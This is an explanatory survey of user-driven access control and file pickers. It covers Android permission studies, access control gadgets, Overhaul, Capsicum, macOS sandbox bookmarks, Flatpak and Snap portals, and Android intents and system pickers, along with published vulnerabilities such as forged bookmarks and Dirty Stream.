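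The second survey showed 186 people screenshots of Android programs and asked when each program could use a resource and when it should be able to. On average across the resources, most people thought programs could not use them before the user pressed the relevant button, and even more thought they should not be able to. Most people realized, however, that a program could obtain their location without a click, and this troubled them less than access to the camera or text messages.

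Permanent access confused them more. Shown a program that sends a text message after a missed call, 62% wrongly believed that Android would let it send messages only in that situation, and 74% thought this was how it should work. Those answers support scheduled gadgets. But both surveys recorded opinions about screenshots and hypothetical situations, so they can't show whether people who use gadgets every day give programs less access than people who use prompts. About four-fifths of the participants in each survey were men, and 92% of those in the second had used a smartphone, at a time when many people had not.

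The researchers also examined the 50 most popular paid and 50 most popular free programs in the Android market on November 3, 2011. They went through each program's menus to see why it used resources such as the camera, location, contacts and text messages. Of 143 accesses, 89, or 62%, directly followed a user action and needed only one-time or session access. Another 23 were scheduled or permanent.

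The result is more favorable when counting programs instead of accesses, because only nine of the 100 programs legitimately needed any access that was not tied to a user's action. Scheduled gadgets would meet the needs of three of these. A fourth, which displayed the user's calendar or messages on the home screen, could have embedded the program that owned them. The other five needed full permanent access, for purposes such as intercepting outgoing calls or responding to incoming messages.

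The conclusion that 95% of programs could do without permanent access depends on what counts as a legitimate need. Eleven of the 143 accesses served advertising or other purposes unrelated to the program's main function, and the researchers could not determine the purpose of another 20. A developer who earned money from location-based advertisements might have classified some of these accesses differently. The sample also predates many programs that work mainly in the background, and popularity in an app store is a poor guide to how often a program runs.

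The researchers also did not measure how often each access occurred. A program that takes one photo when the user asks and checks its location every minute has two kinds of access, but nearly all its operations run without a click. Gadgets can still handle the photo access, however often the program checks its location.

*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that resources programs use mostly in response to the user may not need separate permission dialogs, as Roesner and colleagues had argued. It recommends that background use have its own authorization, perhaps when the program starts.

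Users click even less often on devices such as augmented-reality glasses, whose programs may use a camera all day. For these devices, Roesner (2014), in *Security and Privacy from Untrusted Applications in Modern and Emerging Client Platforms*, proposed instead that objects in the surroundings specify what programs could record, so that the wearer would not have to make every decision.

### Prompts, and a game made of location buttons

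Roesner and colleagues added to Yee's case against warnings by arguing that designers who rely on prompts must either annoy users or grant too much access. If a phone showed a prompt every time a program tried to use the camera, people would soon learn to dismiss it. iOS generally avoided this by asking only the first time, but once the user agreed, the program could use the camera at any time, much as if the user had accepted an Android permission list. A gadget can grant access separately for each photo without adding a step, because the user has to press a button to take the photo anyway.

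The same lack of interruption helps an attacker. Roesner and colleagues describe a game of tic-tac-toe in which the circles are genuine location gadgets, so a player who places a circle also sends the game her location. Every condition of the trusted path holds, since the gadget is genuine, fully visible and displayed for long enough, and the player herself presses it. But she thinks it is a game piece. A game could exploit a key combination in the same way by telling players to press Ctrl-V to win, which would give it whatever they had last copied, possibly a password.

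The researchers concede that gadgets may make such tricks easier to design than prompts do, but reply that prompts can also be used to deceive and that people click through them anyway. They add that disguising a location button as a game piece is plainly malicious and could expose the developer to legal action, whereas a program that asks for too many permissions can claim an innocent reason.

The first reply is reasonable, but the researchers ran no experiment comparing how often each method fools people, and their own pointer test shows how readily people accept a program's account of what a button does. The second reply helps only after someone discovers the trick. A better defense is that each deception yields little. A click on one circle gives away a single location reading, whereas a careless "Allow" can give away every reading from then on. This defense is weaker for the clipboard,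 where a single paste may be all the attacker needs. A file picker is harder to disguise, because the user has to find and select a named item, and few games could give a plausible reason for opening a tax return.

The design does not cover two other risks. A user may install a fake Facebook program and willingly give it access to the camera. Any program that has a photo can also send it anywhere, because every program receives network access by default. The researchers thought that approving network connections was too much to expect of most users. Instead, they let a program give the system a hidden list of the sites it needs to contact, and the system blocks all others. This protects the users of an honest program if an attacker takes it over, but a dishonest developer can leave the list out.

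### Bringing user-driven access control to existing systems

ServiceOS was a research system, and the gadgets depended on its ability to place one program securely inside another's window. Android lacked this ability. *LayerCake*, a modified version of Android that Roesner and Kohno of the University of Washington presented in 2013, added it. One program's screen can contain part of another program, much as a web page can contain a frame from a different site. Roesner and Kohno used it to embed advertisements, Facebook's "Like" button and access control gadgets. This showed that a real phone system could support the approach, but phone makers would have had to adopt the modified Android before any user could benefit.

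*Overhaul*, by Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, modifies the kernel and window system of desktop Linux but leaves existing programs unchanged, so they don't need to embed gadgets. It records when each program last received genuine input from the keyboard or mouse, and lets the program use the camera, microphone, clipboard or screen contents only within two seconds of that input. A limit of less than one second sometimes blocked legitimate programs.

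Matching a click to a program is hard because the part of the program that receives the click is often not the part that turns on the camera. In a browser, the main window may receive the click and then send a message to the separate process that runs the tab, which starts the video call. Overhaul therefore passes along the time of the last input whenever one process starts another or sends it a message.

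When a program uses the camera or microphone, or captures the screen, an alert appears at the top of the display. The alert includes a picture the user chose beforehand (a cat in the researchers' example), so that malicious software can't produce a convincing fake.

Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is weaker than that of gadgets, because Overhaul detects the user's click but not what the user meant by it. Someone who presses Play in a music program gives it two seconds in which it may turn on the microphone. The alert would reveal this, but only after the program had access. Overhaul shows no alert for clipboard access because people copy and paste too often, so the music program could read a copied password without any visible sign.

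Overhaul does better against spyware that runs in the background and never receives a click. One of the researchers ran such a program, written for the test, for 21 days on two personal computers, one of them protected by Overhaul. The spyware collected passwords, voice recordings and pictures of a bank account on the unprotected machine but nothing on the protected one, where no legitimate program failed. The test covered only one person and the kind of attack that Overhaul was built to stop.

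The researchers also tested Overhaul with 46 computer science students, who all found that making a Skype call felt the same as usual. While they searched the web, a hidden program tried to use the camera, and Overhaul blocked it and displayed an alert. Twenty-four students stopped at once to report the alert, 16 mentioned it when asked afterwards, and six had noticed nothing. The students knew they were testing a security system, so other people might pay less attention to the alerts.

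The slowdown was less than 3% in the worst of the researchers' measurements. Delayed screenshots failed in several tools because the permission expired before the delay ended, and programs that take pictures on a schedule could not work at all. Among 58 programs that use the protected resources, the only questionable alert came from Skype, which tried to turn on the camera as soon as it started.

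*Aware* (2016) describes a system that controls how phone programs use devices such as the camera and microphone. The system combines system defenses with interface changes to counter attacks that exploit a user's real approval. It blocked every tested attack that lacked the user's consent, with a slowdown of at most 4.79%. It still depends on users to spot attempts to trick them and hijack requests they have approved, and it helped them identify 82% of these attempts.

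LayerCake and Overhaul both required a modified operating system, but *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) set out to provide user-driven access control on unmodified Android, using real open-source programs. Without a special kernel to keep a program away from the access-control gadgets, the assurance has to come from examining the program. *AUDACIOUS* combined static analysis, which inspects a program's code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which checks its behavior as it runs. It also tracked where sensitive information flowed, which the 2012 design had not addressed. Users could keep their existing phones, but someone, such as an app store, would have to analyze each program and reject those that failed.

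## File pickers in desktop sandboxes and browsers, 2010 to 2026

Roesner and colleagues had to place their gadgets inside other programs' windows, which required a modified operating system. A file picker is easier to add because it opens in its own window. macOS, Flatpak and Snap all have file pickers that act as powerboxes for confined programs. Flatpak and Snap are the two main systems for packaging confined desktop programs on Linux. *A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) describes the Linux pickers as a form of user-driven access control.

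These pickers look like ordinary file dialogs to the user. They differ in which process draws the window, what the program receives, what prevents it from opening anything else, and whether its access persists after a restart.

### The open panel on macOS

macOS confines programs with a mechanism called App Sandbox, which Apple requires for programs in its Mac App Store. When a sandboxed program first runs, macOS creates a container for it, a private folder where it can read and write freely. The user's letters and photos are elsewhere on the disk.

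A sandboxed macOS editor can open a user's file through the system's open panel. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, the system displays the panel in a separate process and extends the editor's sandbox to include whatever the user selects. Dragging a file onto the editor's Dock icon also grants access to it. The developer declares in advance whether the program needs read-only or read-write access to selected files. A hijacked document viewer limited to read-only access therefore can't use access granted through the panel to damage the file.

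Microsoft's *Analyzing CVE-2025-31191* (2025) explains what passes between the processes, much of which the company's researchers worked out by reverse engineering macOS. The panel service runs outside the sandbox. After the user selects a file, it sends the editor a token called a sandbox extension, which the kernel created and signed. The token contains the file's path, information identifying the file on disk, and the permitted operations. The token is a capability because its signature is computed from these contents and a secret key, so a program that altered the path would need the key to produce a matching signature.

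A program can give up its access by telling macOS that it has finished with the file. Apple calls this revoking access, but the program has to do it voluntarily, so it does not stop a program from keeping the file open.

macOS also treats running a file differently from reading or writing it. A program can't use the panel's grant to run software from a folder the user selected, and its developer must make a separate declaration before it can write programs there. Without these limits, a hijacked editor could save a malicious program next to the letter and start it.

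### Remembering the user's choice

The kernel generates a new signing key each time the Mac starts, so tokens from before a restart no longer work. Without another way to regain access, an editor with a list of recent documents would have to ask the user to select each one again in the panel.

Apple's solution is the security-scoped bookmark, a stored record that a program can exchange for a new token. The editor first sends its token for the letter to ScopedBookmarkAgent, a process outside the sandbox. The agent checks the token and returns a bookmark signed with a long-term key. The editor saves the bookmark in its own files and sends it back after a restart. The agent then checks the signature and supplies a new token, so the user doesn't see a second panel. A program that no longer needs to change the letter can ask for a read-only bookmark.

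Because the program stores its own bookmarks, it can edit them, and only the signature prevents it from adding files the user never chose. The agent derives each program's signing key from a secret in the keychain, the macOS password store. An access control list allowed only the agent to read this secret, but in April 2024 Microsoft discovered that other processes could still replace it. Malicious code inside a sandboxed program could substitute a secret it knew, and the agent would then accept forged bookmarks.

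The flaw affected every sandboxed program that used these bookmarks, and an attack required no action from the user. Microsoft added that an attack through its own Office programs would have to be complex and would work only if the user had enabled macros. Apple fixed the flaw on March 31, 2025.

The open panel worked correctly, but an attacker could bypass it by forging the record of an earlier selection. Any powerbox that remembers selections gives attackers this second target. Protecting the records requires stopping attackers from replacing the key that authenticates them, as well as from stealing it.

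When macOS cannot retrieve the key, no files are exposed, but programs lose access to documents their users expect them to remember. In *Creating file bookmarks doesn't work anymore on macOS 15 Sequoia*, a developer reported that existing bookmarks had suddenly stopped working some days after a system update. Trying to create new ones produced an error message that macOS had failed to retrieve the key.

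Bookmarks can also pass access from one program to another, which is useful for a large application with several parts. Apple lets a program create a bookmark without the long-term security scope and send it to a helper process, which gains access to the file by opening the bookmark. The user selected the letter for the editor, but the editor decides which helpers receive it.

### Capsicum and the parts of a browser

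Unix file descriptors were already close to capabilities. In 2010, *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, built on them for FreeBSD, a Unix-like system. Ordinary descriptors did not confine a program well, because the program could still open other files by name and the descriptors themselves allowed too much. For example, a program with a read-only descriptor could still change the file's permission settings.

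Capsicum dealt with the first weakness by adding a capability mode. A process that enters this mode loses access to file paths, process IDs and other system-wide names. It can't leave the mode, and any process it starts inherits the mode. It can use only the descriptors it already holds or later receives.

To address the second weakness, Watson and colleagues wrapped each descriptor in a list of permissions, chosen from about 60 possible operations. A program can copy a wrapped descriptor with fewer permissions, but never more.

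A descriptor can also stand for a folder. A program with a descriptor for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` inside it but can't use `../etc/passwd` to reach the password file. Capsicum bans `..` altogether in such requests because Watson and colleagues worried that two cooperating programs could escape the folder they were granted by moving folders around while the kernel was checking a path. Checking that each requested path begins with the folder's name is therefore not enough to grant a folder safely.

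The researchers tested Capsicum on Google's Chromium browser. Like the DarpaBrowser, Chromium interprets web pages in separate processes, called renderers, from the main process, which holds the user's authority and can open the user's files. Chromium's developers had already assumed that renderers could not open files themselves, and the main process passed them items such as fonts as open file descriptors, so adapting the browser to Capsicum took only about 100 lines of code.

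Chromium's sandboxes on other systems in 2010 were less complete. On Windows, renderers ran with an identity that had few permissions, much as Polaris's pets did. This relied on access control lists, so it did not protect files on disks without support for such lists, including many USB sticks. The Windows sandbox module had 22,000 lines of code. One of the Linux versions let a renderer read any file on the disk, so a file dialog in Chromium's main process could not act as a powerbox for it.

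Capsicum had no picker. Watson and colleagues suggested further research on powerboxes and drag-and-drop, with the picker passing descriptors to confined programs. They added that running Plash, Seaborn's shell, on top of Capsicum would improve application compatibility for Capsicum's users.

FreeBSD still lacked a general way to revoke a descriptor in October 2025, when developers discussed the problem in *Re: Capsicum revocable (proxy) file descriptors* (2025). Gleb Popov suggested giving Firefox a descriptor for a temporary file, then copying the result to its destination. Polaris had used copies in a similar way. Another developer replied that this would add disk writes and switching between processes, and would not work for network connections.

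Sandboxing the compression program gzip with Capsicum added only about 2.4 milliseconds at startup. The researchers considered programming effort the largest obstacle, because developers had to divide existing software into parts and decide what each part needed. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) found that under 1% of the packages on each operating system it covered used sandboxing functions directly. More packages benefit indirectly because they depend on others that do. Flatpak and Snap avoid much of this programming work by confining a whole program from the outside.

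### One letter's path through Flatpak

Flatpak starts each program with its own view of the file system, containing only the locations its package has permission to use. If the package has no permission for the Documents folder, that folder is missing from the program's view.

Suppose Ana wants to open `/home/ana/Documents/letter.txt` in a sandboxed editor with no access to her files. The editor calls a portal, a service outside the sandbox that performs actions for programs inside it. The portal's backend displays the dialog, according to Flatpak's *File Chooser*. Ana selects the letter, and the portal registers it with a second service, the document portal.

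The document portal makes the letter available at a new path, such as `/run/user/1000/doc/4f2c91/letter.txt`, where 1000 is Ana's user ID and `4f2c91` identifies the letter's entry in the portal. The editor receives this path, as Flatpak's *libportal Reference Manual* describes, and can open it like any other file.

According to Flatpak's *Documents & FUSE*, the document portal is a separate program that provides a virtual file system and relays operations to the real files. When the editor saves the letter at the new path, the change therefore goes to the original, not to a copy. Polaris needed a synchronizer to do this.

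Flatpak's *Document portal* describes a virtual file system that shows each sandboxed program only the documents it may use, so a game on the same computer would not see the letter there. The portal records which programs can read or write each document, and which can pass their access on to others. Another permission lets a program delete the document's entry without deleting the file. Software outside the sandbox can list these records and revoke permissions.

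A program inside the sandbox can't check whether a particular file is in the portal. But since version 5 of the interface, a program that can read a document can also request its real path. The editor could therefore learn the names of the folders that contain Ana's letter, and those names might be private.

A program that adds a document to the portal must prove that it already has access to the file by supplying an open file descriptor. An April 2026 advisory about another Flatpak service illustrates the value of this rule (Openwall, 2026). That service accepted file paths from sandboxed programs. A program could supply a path that led elsewhere on the disk, and the service, acting as a confused deputy, would follow it and expose the file. This gave programs access to every file on the host and a way to run code outside the sandbox. Flatpak's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.16.4.

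On Flatpak, a program normally keeps access across sessions to files the user selects through the chooser. On macOS, the developer has to request a bookmark for this. Lasting access suits an editor with a list of recent documents. But a file converter used once on a medical letter also keeps access to that letter, unless someone revokes the permission. The number of files a program can reach therefore tends to grow as people use it.

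Snap programs can use the same portals, with some limitations. Snapcraft's *XDG Desktop Portals* warns developers that the program sees a different path from the one the user chose. Files also lose their executable permission when they pass through the portal, and selecting a folder requires a recent enough version of the portal software.

### Packages that can already read the home folder

A Flatpak package can include permissions that apply from installation. For example, `filesystem=home` gives it access to the user's home folder, and `filesystem=host` gives it access to most of the disk. If Ana's editor has either permission, it can read everything in Documents, including the letter, before she selects a file. The chooser then grants no new access to those files, because installing the package already granted it.

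Home access can also defeat the rest of the sandbox. Dunlap and colleagues point out that a Flatpak program with this permission could write to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run outside the sandbox when the user opens a terminal. Snap's equivalent permission excludes hidden files such as `.bashrc`. Snap can do this because it checks individual paths, whereas Flatpak makes whole folders visible.

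Dunlap and colleagues compared 283 desktop programs that were available as both Flatpaks and Snaps in September 2020. They found that 27.6% of the Flatpak versions had access to the host's files, compared with 9.9% of the Snap versions. The Flatpak figure rises to 43% when it includes all broad file permissions, such as access to the home folder. Another 34% of the Flatpak versions had narrower permissions, such as access to one folder. Only the remaining 23% had no file permissions of this kind and would have had to rely on portals to reach the user's documents.

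A smaller count gave a similar result. TheEvilSkeleton (2021), in *Response to flatkill.org*, checked the 50 most popular programs on Flathub, the main Flatpak store, and found that 23 could access the home folder or the host. TheEvilSkeleton was answering a critic of Flatpak and, like Dunlap and colleagues, presented the figures as evidence that most programs did not have host access. Both were right, but more than two-fifths of programs could reach the user's files without going through the picker, so it is weak protection for someone who doesn't check permissions before installing.

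These counts are several years old, and Flathub has since grown to more than 3,000 programs. Permissions were showing signs of improvement at the time. Over the ten months to July 2021, about 30% of the programs in the larger study changed their permissions, and roughly 90% of the new permissions were narrow ones. The Signal messenger, for instance, dropped its access to the whole home folder.

Catanzaro (2025), in *Fedora Must (Carefully) Embrace Flathub*, was much less optimistic. He supports Flatpak and wants Fedora Linux to offer Flathub by default, but he wrote that permissions on Flathub were extremely broad, "as often as not making a total mockery of the sandbox." He based this on his own judgment, without a new count. According to him, Flatpak's community originally accepted broad permissions as a temporary measure to make programs easy to package, but a decade later the stricter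 rules had still not arrived.

Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* advises developers to use portals wherever possible and to avoid access to the whole home folder. One reason packages don't follow this advice is that the program's own code has to call the portal. The person who packages a program for Flathub is often not its developer and may be unable to change the code. Polaris could replace the dialog in an unmodified copy of Excel, but a packager who can't do the same has to choose between granting broad access and shipping a program that can't open the user's files.

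Users can remove a permission with a command or with a graphical tool called Flatseal. They can still open files in the program afterwards if it uses the portal, but otherwise it may lose access to their documents.

macOS has broad permissions too. Developers can declare that a program needs the Music, Movies or Photos folder, so that it does not have to request every song or picture. Access to the whole disk, which backup software needs, is harder to obtain, because no declaration by the developer is enough. The user has to turn it on in System Settings. Yee suggested a similarly deliberate step for search tools and disk utilities.

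### When one file refers to others

Some programs have broad permissions because they need more than the single file a user selects. Polaris had this problem with linked spreadsheets, and GNOME, a Linux desktop project, has it with its image viewer, Loupe. A person who opens one photo expects the arrow keys to show the next. The portal gives Loupe only the selected photo, so GNOME's *Flatpak Limitations* lists access to the host's files as a partial workaround. Similarly, if an SVG drawing incorporates a picture from another file, Loupe displays the drawing without that picture, and GNOME has no workaround.

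Even saving can require access to a neighboring file. Many programs write the new version under a temporary name and then move it over the old one, so that a crash can't leave a half-written document. This requires permission to write in the folder. Word's temporary files were one reason Polaris worked on copies, and GNOME lists the same difficulty as an upcoming problem for Loupe.

The simplest remedy is to have the user choose a folder. On macOS, choosing a folder extends the program's sandbox to everything in the folder, including nested folders. Flatpak's document portal has supported folders since version 4. A folder suits Loupe because someone looking through holiday photos has the whole set in mind.

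Selecting a folder works less well when the linked files are scattered. In *Accessing linked files when sandboxed*, Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, suggested that a program find the deepest folder containing all the files it needs, ask the user to select it, and then save bookmarks for the files. If a brochure is in Documents and its logo is in Downloads, however, that folder is likely to be the user's home folder. A malicious program could then keep access to the whole folder, while an honest one would keep bookmarks for only the brochure and the logo.

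Quinn's method also reverses the usual roles, because the program chooses the folder and the user only confirms it. Seaborn ruled out default paths in his chooser for the same reason. A stranger's document could exploit a program that uses Quinn's method by linking to a distant file, which would make the program request a much larger folder.

Selecting files individually avoids granting access to unrelated ones. Flatpak's chooser lets the user select several files at once, and Office on the Mac has a function that lets a macro request access to a list of files, which Microsoft describes as requiring heavy user interaction. Selecting each file is manageable for a brochure with six pictures in one folder, but a software project may have hundreds of source files, and the person opening it may not know what they are all for.

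Another reply in the Apple discussion recommended copying the selected files into the program's private folder, which Apple's current file system can do without using extra space. The project then keeps working if the user moves or deletes the originals. However, the program also keeps the contents of any original the user deletes, and later corrections to an original don't reach the project.

Apple also lets developers declare that certain file types are related to the documents their program opens. The program identifies the user's document and the related file it wants, and macOS automatically extends the sandbox to include that file. A video player might get subtitles this way. The user selects only the document and sees no second dialog, but the developer has decided which file types come with it. A narrower relationship is less likely to surprise the user.

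For projects, macOS offers bookmarks that belong to a document. The project file stores a bookmark for each source file or image, and any program with access to the project can use them. A stranger can write the path of the user's tax return into a project file, but that doesn't create a bookmark, which avoids the problem that stopped Polaris from opening every file a spreadsheet mentioned. The bookmarks also preserve choices the user has already made, such as selecting a logo to add to a brochure. However, when the user later opens the brochure in a different program, that program gains access to everything the brochure has bookmarks for, although the panel shows only one file.

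Linux developers have discussed something similar. *Neighboring Files and Folders* presents designs that would let a program obtain files related to the one the user opened, with an option to ask the user every time. It notes that these designs are not GNOME's current choice. Asking every time would bring back the permission prompt, but the portal would have to determine which files belong together if it never asked.

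The table compares the main designs, with a Flatpak package that has home access included for contrast.

| Design | Which process draws the picker? | What does the program receive? | What enforces the grant? | Does access survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS open panel | A system service outside the sandbox | The file's location and a signed token | The kernel | No |
| macOS security-scoped bookmark | None after the first selection | A new token in exchange for the bookmark | ScopedBookmarkAgent and the kernel | Yes |
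| Capsicum | None; another process supplies the file | A descriptor with a list of permitted operations | The FreeBSD kernel | No |
| Flatpak file chooser | The portal's backend, outside the sandbox | A path inside the document portal | The program's restricted view of the disk and the document portal | Yes |
| Flatpak package with home access | The portal's backend or the program itself | A path to a file it could already open | Nothing specific to the selected file | Yes, from installation onward |

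## Intents and pickers on phones, 2008 to 2026

Android has isolated apps since its first release in 2008, so its developers had to find ways for apps to share things, whereas Linux developers had to confine desktop programs that expected to read the whole home folder. An Android mail app can't open an attachment in a separate picture viewer by passing along a path, because the viewer has no permission to read the mail app's storage. Android solves this with intents, which carry requests between apps, and content addresses, which identify single items and can come with permission to use them. The two can form a powerbox when a selection by the user connects them, but many intents involve no selection.

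### What an intent does

An intent is a message that requests an action. A travel app can have Android show a hotel on a map by creating an intent with the action `ACTION_VIEW` and the hotel's location, without needing to know which map app the user has. Each map app declares in an intent filter which actions and kinds of data it accepts, and Android compares the intent with these filters.

Google calls this an implicit intent. An explicit intent names the exact component to start, and Android starts it immediately without involving the user. If only one installed app matches an implicit intent, Android opens that app at once. If several match, a dialog lists them, and the user can pick one and make it the default. A developer who wants the user to choose every time has to request the dialog with `createChooser()`.

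Even when this dialog appears, the user chooses an app, not an item. The travel app has already selected the location to send, and it receives no data in return.

A booking app can fill in the details of an event and open the calendar app with `ACTION_INSERT`, which Google's *Content provider basics* describes as the preferred method for recurring events. The user then checks the event and saves it there. This is sometimes the safest arrangement, because the booking app never gains access to the calendar and there is no grant to revoke later.

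Any installed app, including a malicious one, can declare an intent filter. This is especially risky with services, which are background components without a window, because the user can't see which one responded. Since version 5.0, Android has rejected implicit intents that try to connect to a service.

### One request for a document

Suppose a form-filling app needs a PDF of a lease but can't read the user's files. Since Android 4.4 (2013), it has been able to use the Storage Access Framework, which includes a file picker that belongs to the system. The table traces the request, based on Google's *Access documents and other files from shared storage* and *Open files using the Storage Access Framework*.

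| What happens | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| The form app sends an intent with the action `ACTION_OPEN_DOCUMENT` and the file type `application/pdf`. | Nothing yet, because the app has named only a kind of item. |
| Android opens the system picker. | Android, to open the real picker. |
| The picker gets lists of matching files from document providers, such as Google Drive. | The picker, to keep these lists from the form app. |
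| The user chooses Drive as the source and taps the lease. | Drive, to supply the file it listed. |
| The form app receives a content address, such as `content://com.example.drive/document/812`, with permission to use it. | Android, to limit the permission to this address and this app. |
| The form app opens the address, and Drive returns the open file. | The form app, to use the lease properly. |

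Two flags set the permission: `FLAG_GRANT_READ_URI_PERMISSION` for reading and `FLAG_GRANT_WRITE_URI_PERMISSION` for writing. (A URI is a standard form of address, like those of web pages.) This picker is a powerbox because the form app had no access to the lease beforehand and gained it only through the user's selection. It needs more trust than the content picker that Roesner and colleagues designed, which could not read the items it helped the user choose.

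Android records which apps may use which addresses and checks this record when an app tries to open one. The address isn't a capability, because any app could write the same address with 813 at the end. An early Android guide, reproduced in Linuxtopia's *URI Permissions*, calls this system a "capability-style model", in which user actions such as opening an attachment create narrow grants. The app that stores the item must declare that it supports such grants.

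The form app may get more access than the user expects. `ACTION_OPEN_DOCUMENT` gives it both read and write access, and if the provider supports deletion, the app can delete the lease. Access normally lasts until the phone restarts, but the app can keep it longer by calling `takePersistableUriPermission()`. A photo editor might do this so the user can return to the last five pictures without selecting them again.

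An app can also use `EXTRA_INITIAL_URI` to suggest where the picker opens. This comes close to the default path that Seaborn ruled out, though the user still has to tap a file.

An app uses `ACTION_OPEN_DOCUMENT_TREE` to request access to a whole folder, including its subfolders. Since Android 11, apps have been unable to use it to request the top level of the phone's storage or the Download folder. This prevents the kind of broad grant that scattered linked files can lead to on a Mac. `ACTION_CREATE_DOCUMENT` saves a new file without overwriting existing ones. If the chosen folder already contains `confirmation.pdf`, Android names the new file `confirmation(1).pdf`.

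### When the source supplies the chooser

Before Android 4.4, the user first chose a source app, which then displayed its own files. Contact selection also worked this way. In Google's example, a birthday greeting app sends an `ACTION_PICK` intent for a contact, which opens the phone's People app. The user selects a friend, and the People app returns that friend's content address with read permission. The greeting app can then look up the friend's birthday and email address, although it has no permission to read the address book.

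The People app is the trusted chooser here, because it can read every contact but passes on only one. Other apps can also offer to answer the same request. If the user chose an impostor as the source, it wouldn't gain access to the address book, but it could return false details so that the greeting goes to a stranger.

Such a grant lasts only until the screen that received it closes. CommonsWare's *Once Again, Uri Access Lifetime Is Shorter Than You Might Think* (2025) warns that if a second screen in the same app needs the item, the first has to pass on the item's address with a separate permission flag. An app can pass an item to another app in much the same way, so the item may reach apps the user didn't choose.

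### Apps that use their permissions for others

The People app reads the address book for an app that isn't allowed to, which is acceptable because the user makes the selection. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app does this without involving the user. They defined permission re-delegation as an app with a permission performing a privileged task for an app without that permission. It is a form of the confused deputy problem in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission the user granted.

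They examined 872 apps: the 16 core apps supplied with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They considered an app at risk if it had a sensitive permission and a public component that could accept messages and run in the background. 320 apps, or 37%, met this definition, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

The researchers searched the code of the 11 core apps for paths from a public component to a protected function, because an app at risk didn't necessarily have a flaw. They then built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five of these apps. For example, any app could imitate the messages sent by the buttons in Settings, and so turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS on and off without the necessary permissions. Another attack made the Desk Clock sound an alarm and vibrate until the user stopped the app. None of the attacks showed the user what was causing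 them.

The researchers' search tool missed some kinds of path, so the core apps may have had more flaws than they found. They did not try to attack the other 309 at-risk apps, so the 37% is weak evidence of how many had exploitable flaws. However, among 50 randomly selected apps with public components, they found only one that checked the sender's permissions to protect a background component. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

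Felt and colleagues proposed that the operating system reduce an app's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged app. This stopped all the attacks they had built, but they expected some apps to need to request more permissions as a result. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the People app from reading the address book for the greeting app. To block the attacks but allow this use, the operating system must detect whether the user made a selection.

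Re-delegation can also happen when one intent contains another. If the receiving app launches the inner intent without checking it, Android treats the request as the receiver's own, and the sender may reach a screen that the receiver keeps private. Android 12 added a tool that warns developers about this. Google recommends sending a `PendingIntent` instead, a prepared request that the receiver can trigger but that runs with the identity of the app that created it. Much like a capability, it lets the receiver start one particular action in the other app.

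### A file name supplied by a stranger

Receiving an item can be risky too. Microsoft (2024) described a flaw called Dirty Stream in apps that accept files from other apps. Many such apps save a copy in their private storage under whatever name the sender supplies. A malicious sender can supply a name that leads elsewhere in that storage, such as to the receiver's settings. The receiver then overwrites its own files with the sender's content, which can expose the user's accounts or give the attacker full control of the app.

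An app that saves a shared file under the filename the sender supplies makes the same mistake Hardy's compiler made with the billing file. The app doesn't need that filename to find the content, because the content address already identifies it. The safest remedy, according to Microsoft, is to ignore the filename and save the copy under a randomly generated one.

When a user shares a file normally, Android shows the share sheet, a list of apps that can accept the file, and the user chooses one. A malicious app can skip this step by sending an explicit intent directly to a vulnerable app. The vulnerable apps that Microsoft identified had more than four billion installations in total, including over a billion for Xiaomi's File Manager and over 500 million for the office program WPS Office. These figures count exposed installations, not attacks. Both apps' developers had fixed the flaw by February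 2024.

### Google makes photo selection the default

For years, Android developers could ignore pickers and request permission to read every photo on the phone. Developers who wanted a custom photo screen needed that permission. Most apps could have worked with less access, since most of the accesses in the 2011 sample of Android apps directly followed a user action.

Android 13 introduced a system photo picker in 2022. Google's *Photo picker* explains that an app receives only the pictures and videos the user selects, and normally loses access when the phone restarts or the app stops. The app can ask Android to extend access, for example to finish uploading a large video. Google has also made the picker available on phones running versions as old as Android 4.4.

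Google then used the rules of its app store, Google Play, to push developers toward the picker. In October 2023, it announced that apps would need to justify the permissions `READ_MEDIA_IMAGES` and `READ_MEDIA_VIDEO`, which give access to all of a user's photos and videos. According to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, the policy has applied in full since May 28, 2025, and Google can remove apps that don't comply. Gallery apps can keep broad access because they manage all of a user's photos, but other apps can't keep it just because their developers prefer a custom photo screen.

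Some developers wanted the picker to give apps the location that a photo file can record, which it withholds. A contributor to Google Issue Tracker complained that this breaks apps that show vacation photos on a map or help people return to where they found mushrooms. Withholding the location is a reasonable default, because most apps don't need it and it may reveal the user's home. But a person who selects photos for a map has shown fairly clearly that they want to share the locations too, and the picker can't include them.

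### The Android contact picker

Google (2026) extended this approach to the address book in March 2026 with the Contact Picker for Android 17. Until then, apps commonly used the `READ_CONTACTS` permission, which covers the entire address book. An app can now send an `ACTION_PICK_CONTACTS` intent that lists the fields it needs, such as email addresses. The system picker displays the contacts that have those fields and a mandatory notice of what the app is requesting. The user can select up to 50 contacts by default, or 100 if the developer raises the limit.

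The selection goes to a separate system component, the session provider, which gives the app a temporary address for reading it. Only the system's own picker may create these sessions, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker*. Android 17 also redirects older `ACTION_PICK` requests for contacts, phone numbers and email addresses to the new picker. Android Authority found in a test version that the system picker had a higher priority than other apps that could answer the same request. That priority makes it much harder for another app to pose as the address book.

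The temporary address offers only limited protection. Android regularly deletes sessions more than 24 hours old, but Google tells developers to save the contact data as soon as they receive it. After the session is deleted, the app can't look up a friend's new phone number, but it still has the old one.

Privacy Guides' *Android 17 will include a native 'Contact Scopes' feature* (2025) pointed out before the release that developers could avoid the picker by continuing to request the whole address book. It preferred Contact Scopes in GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, because that feature limits which contacts an app can see even if the developer changes nothing. Polaris also worked with unmodified apps, which was an advantage over Flatpak's portals.

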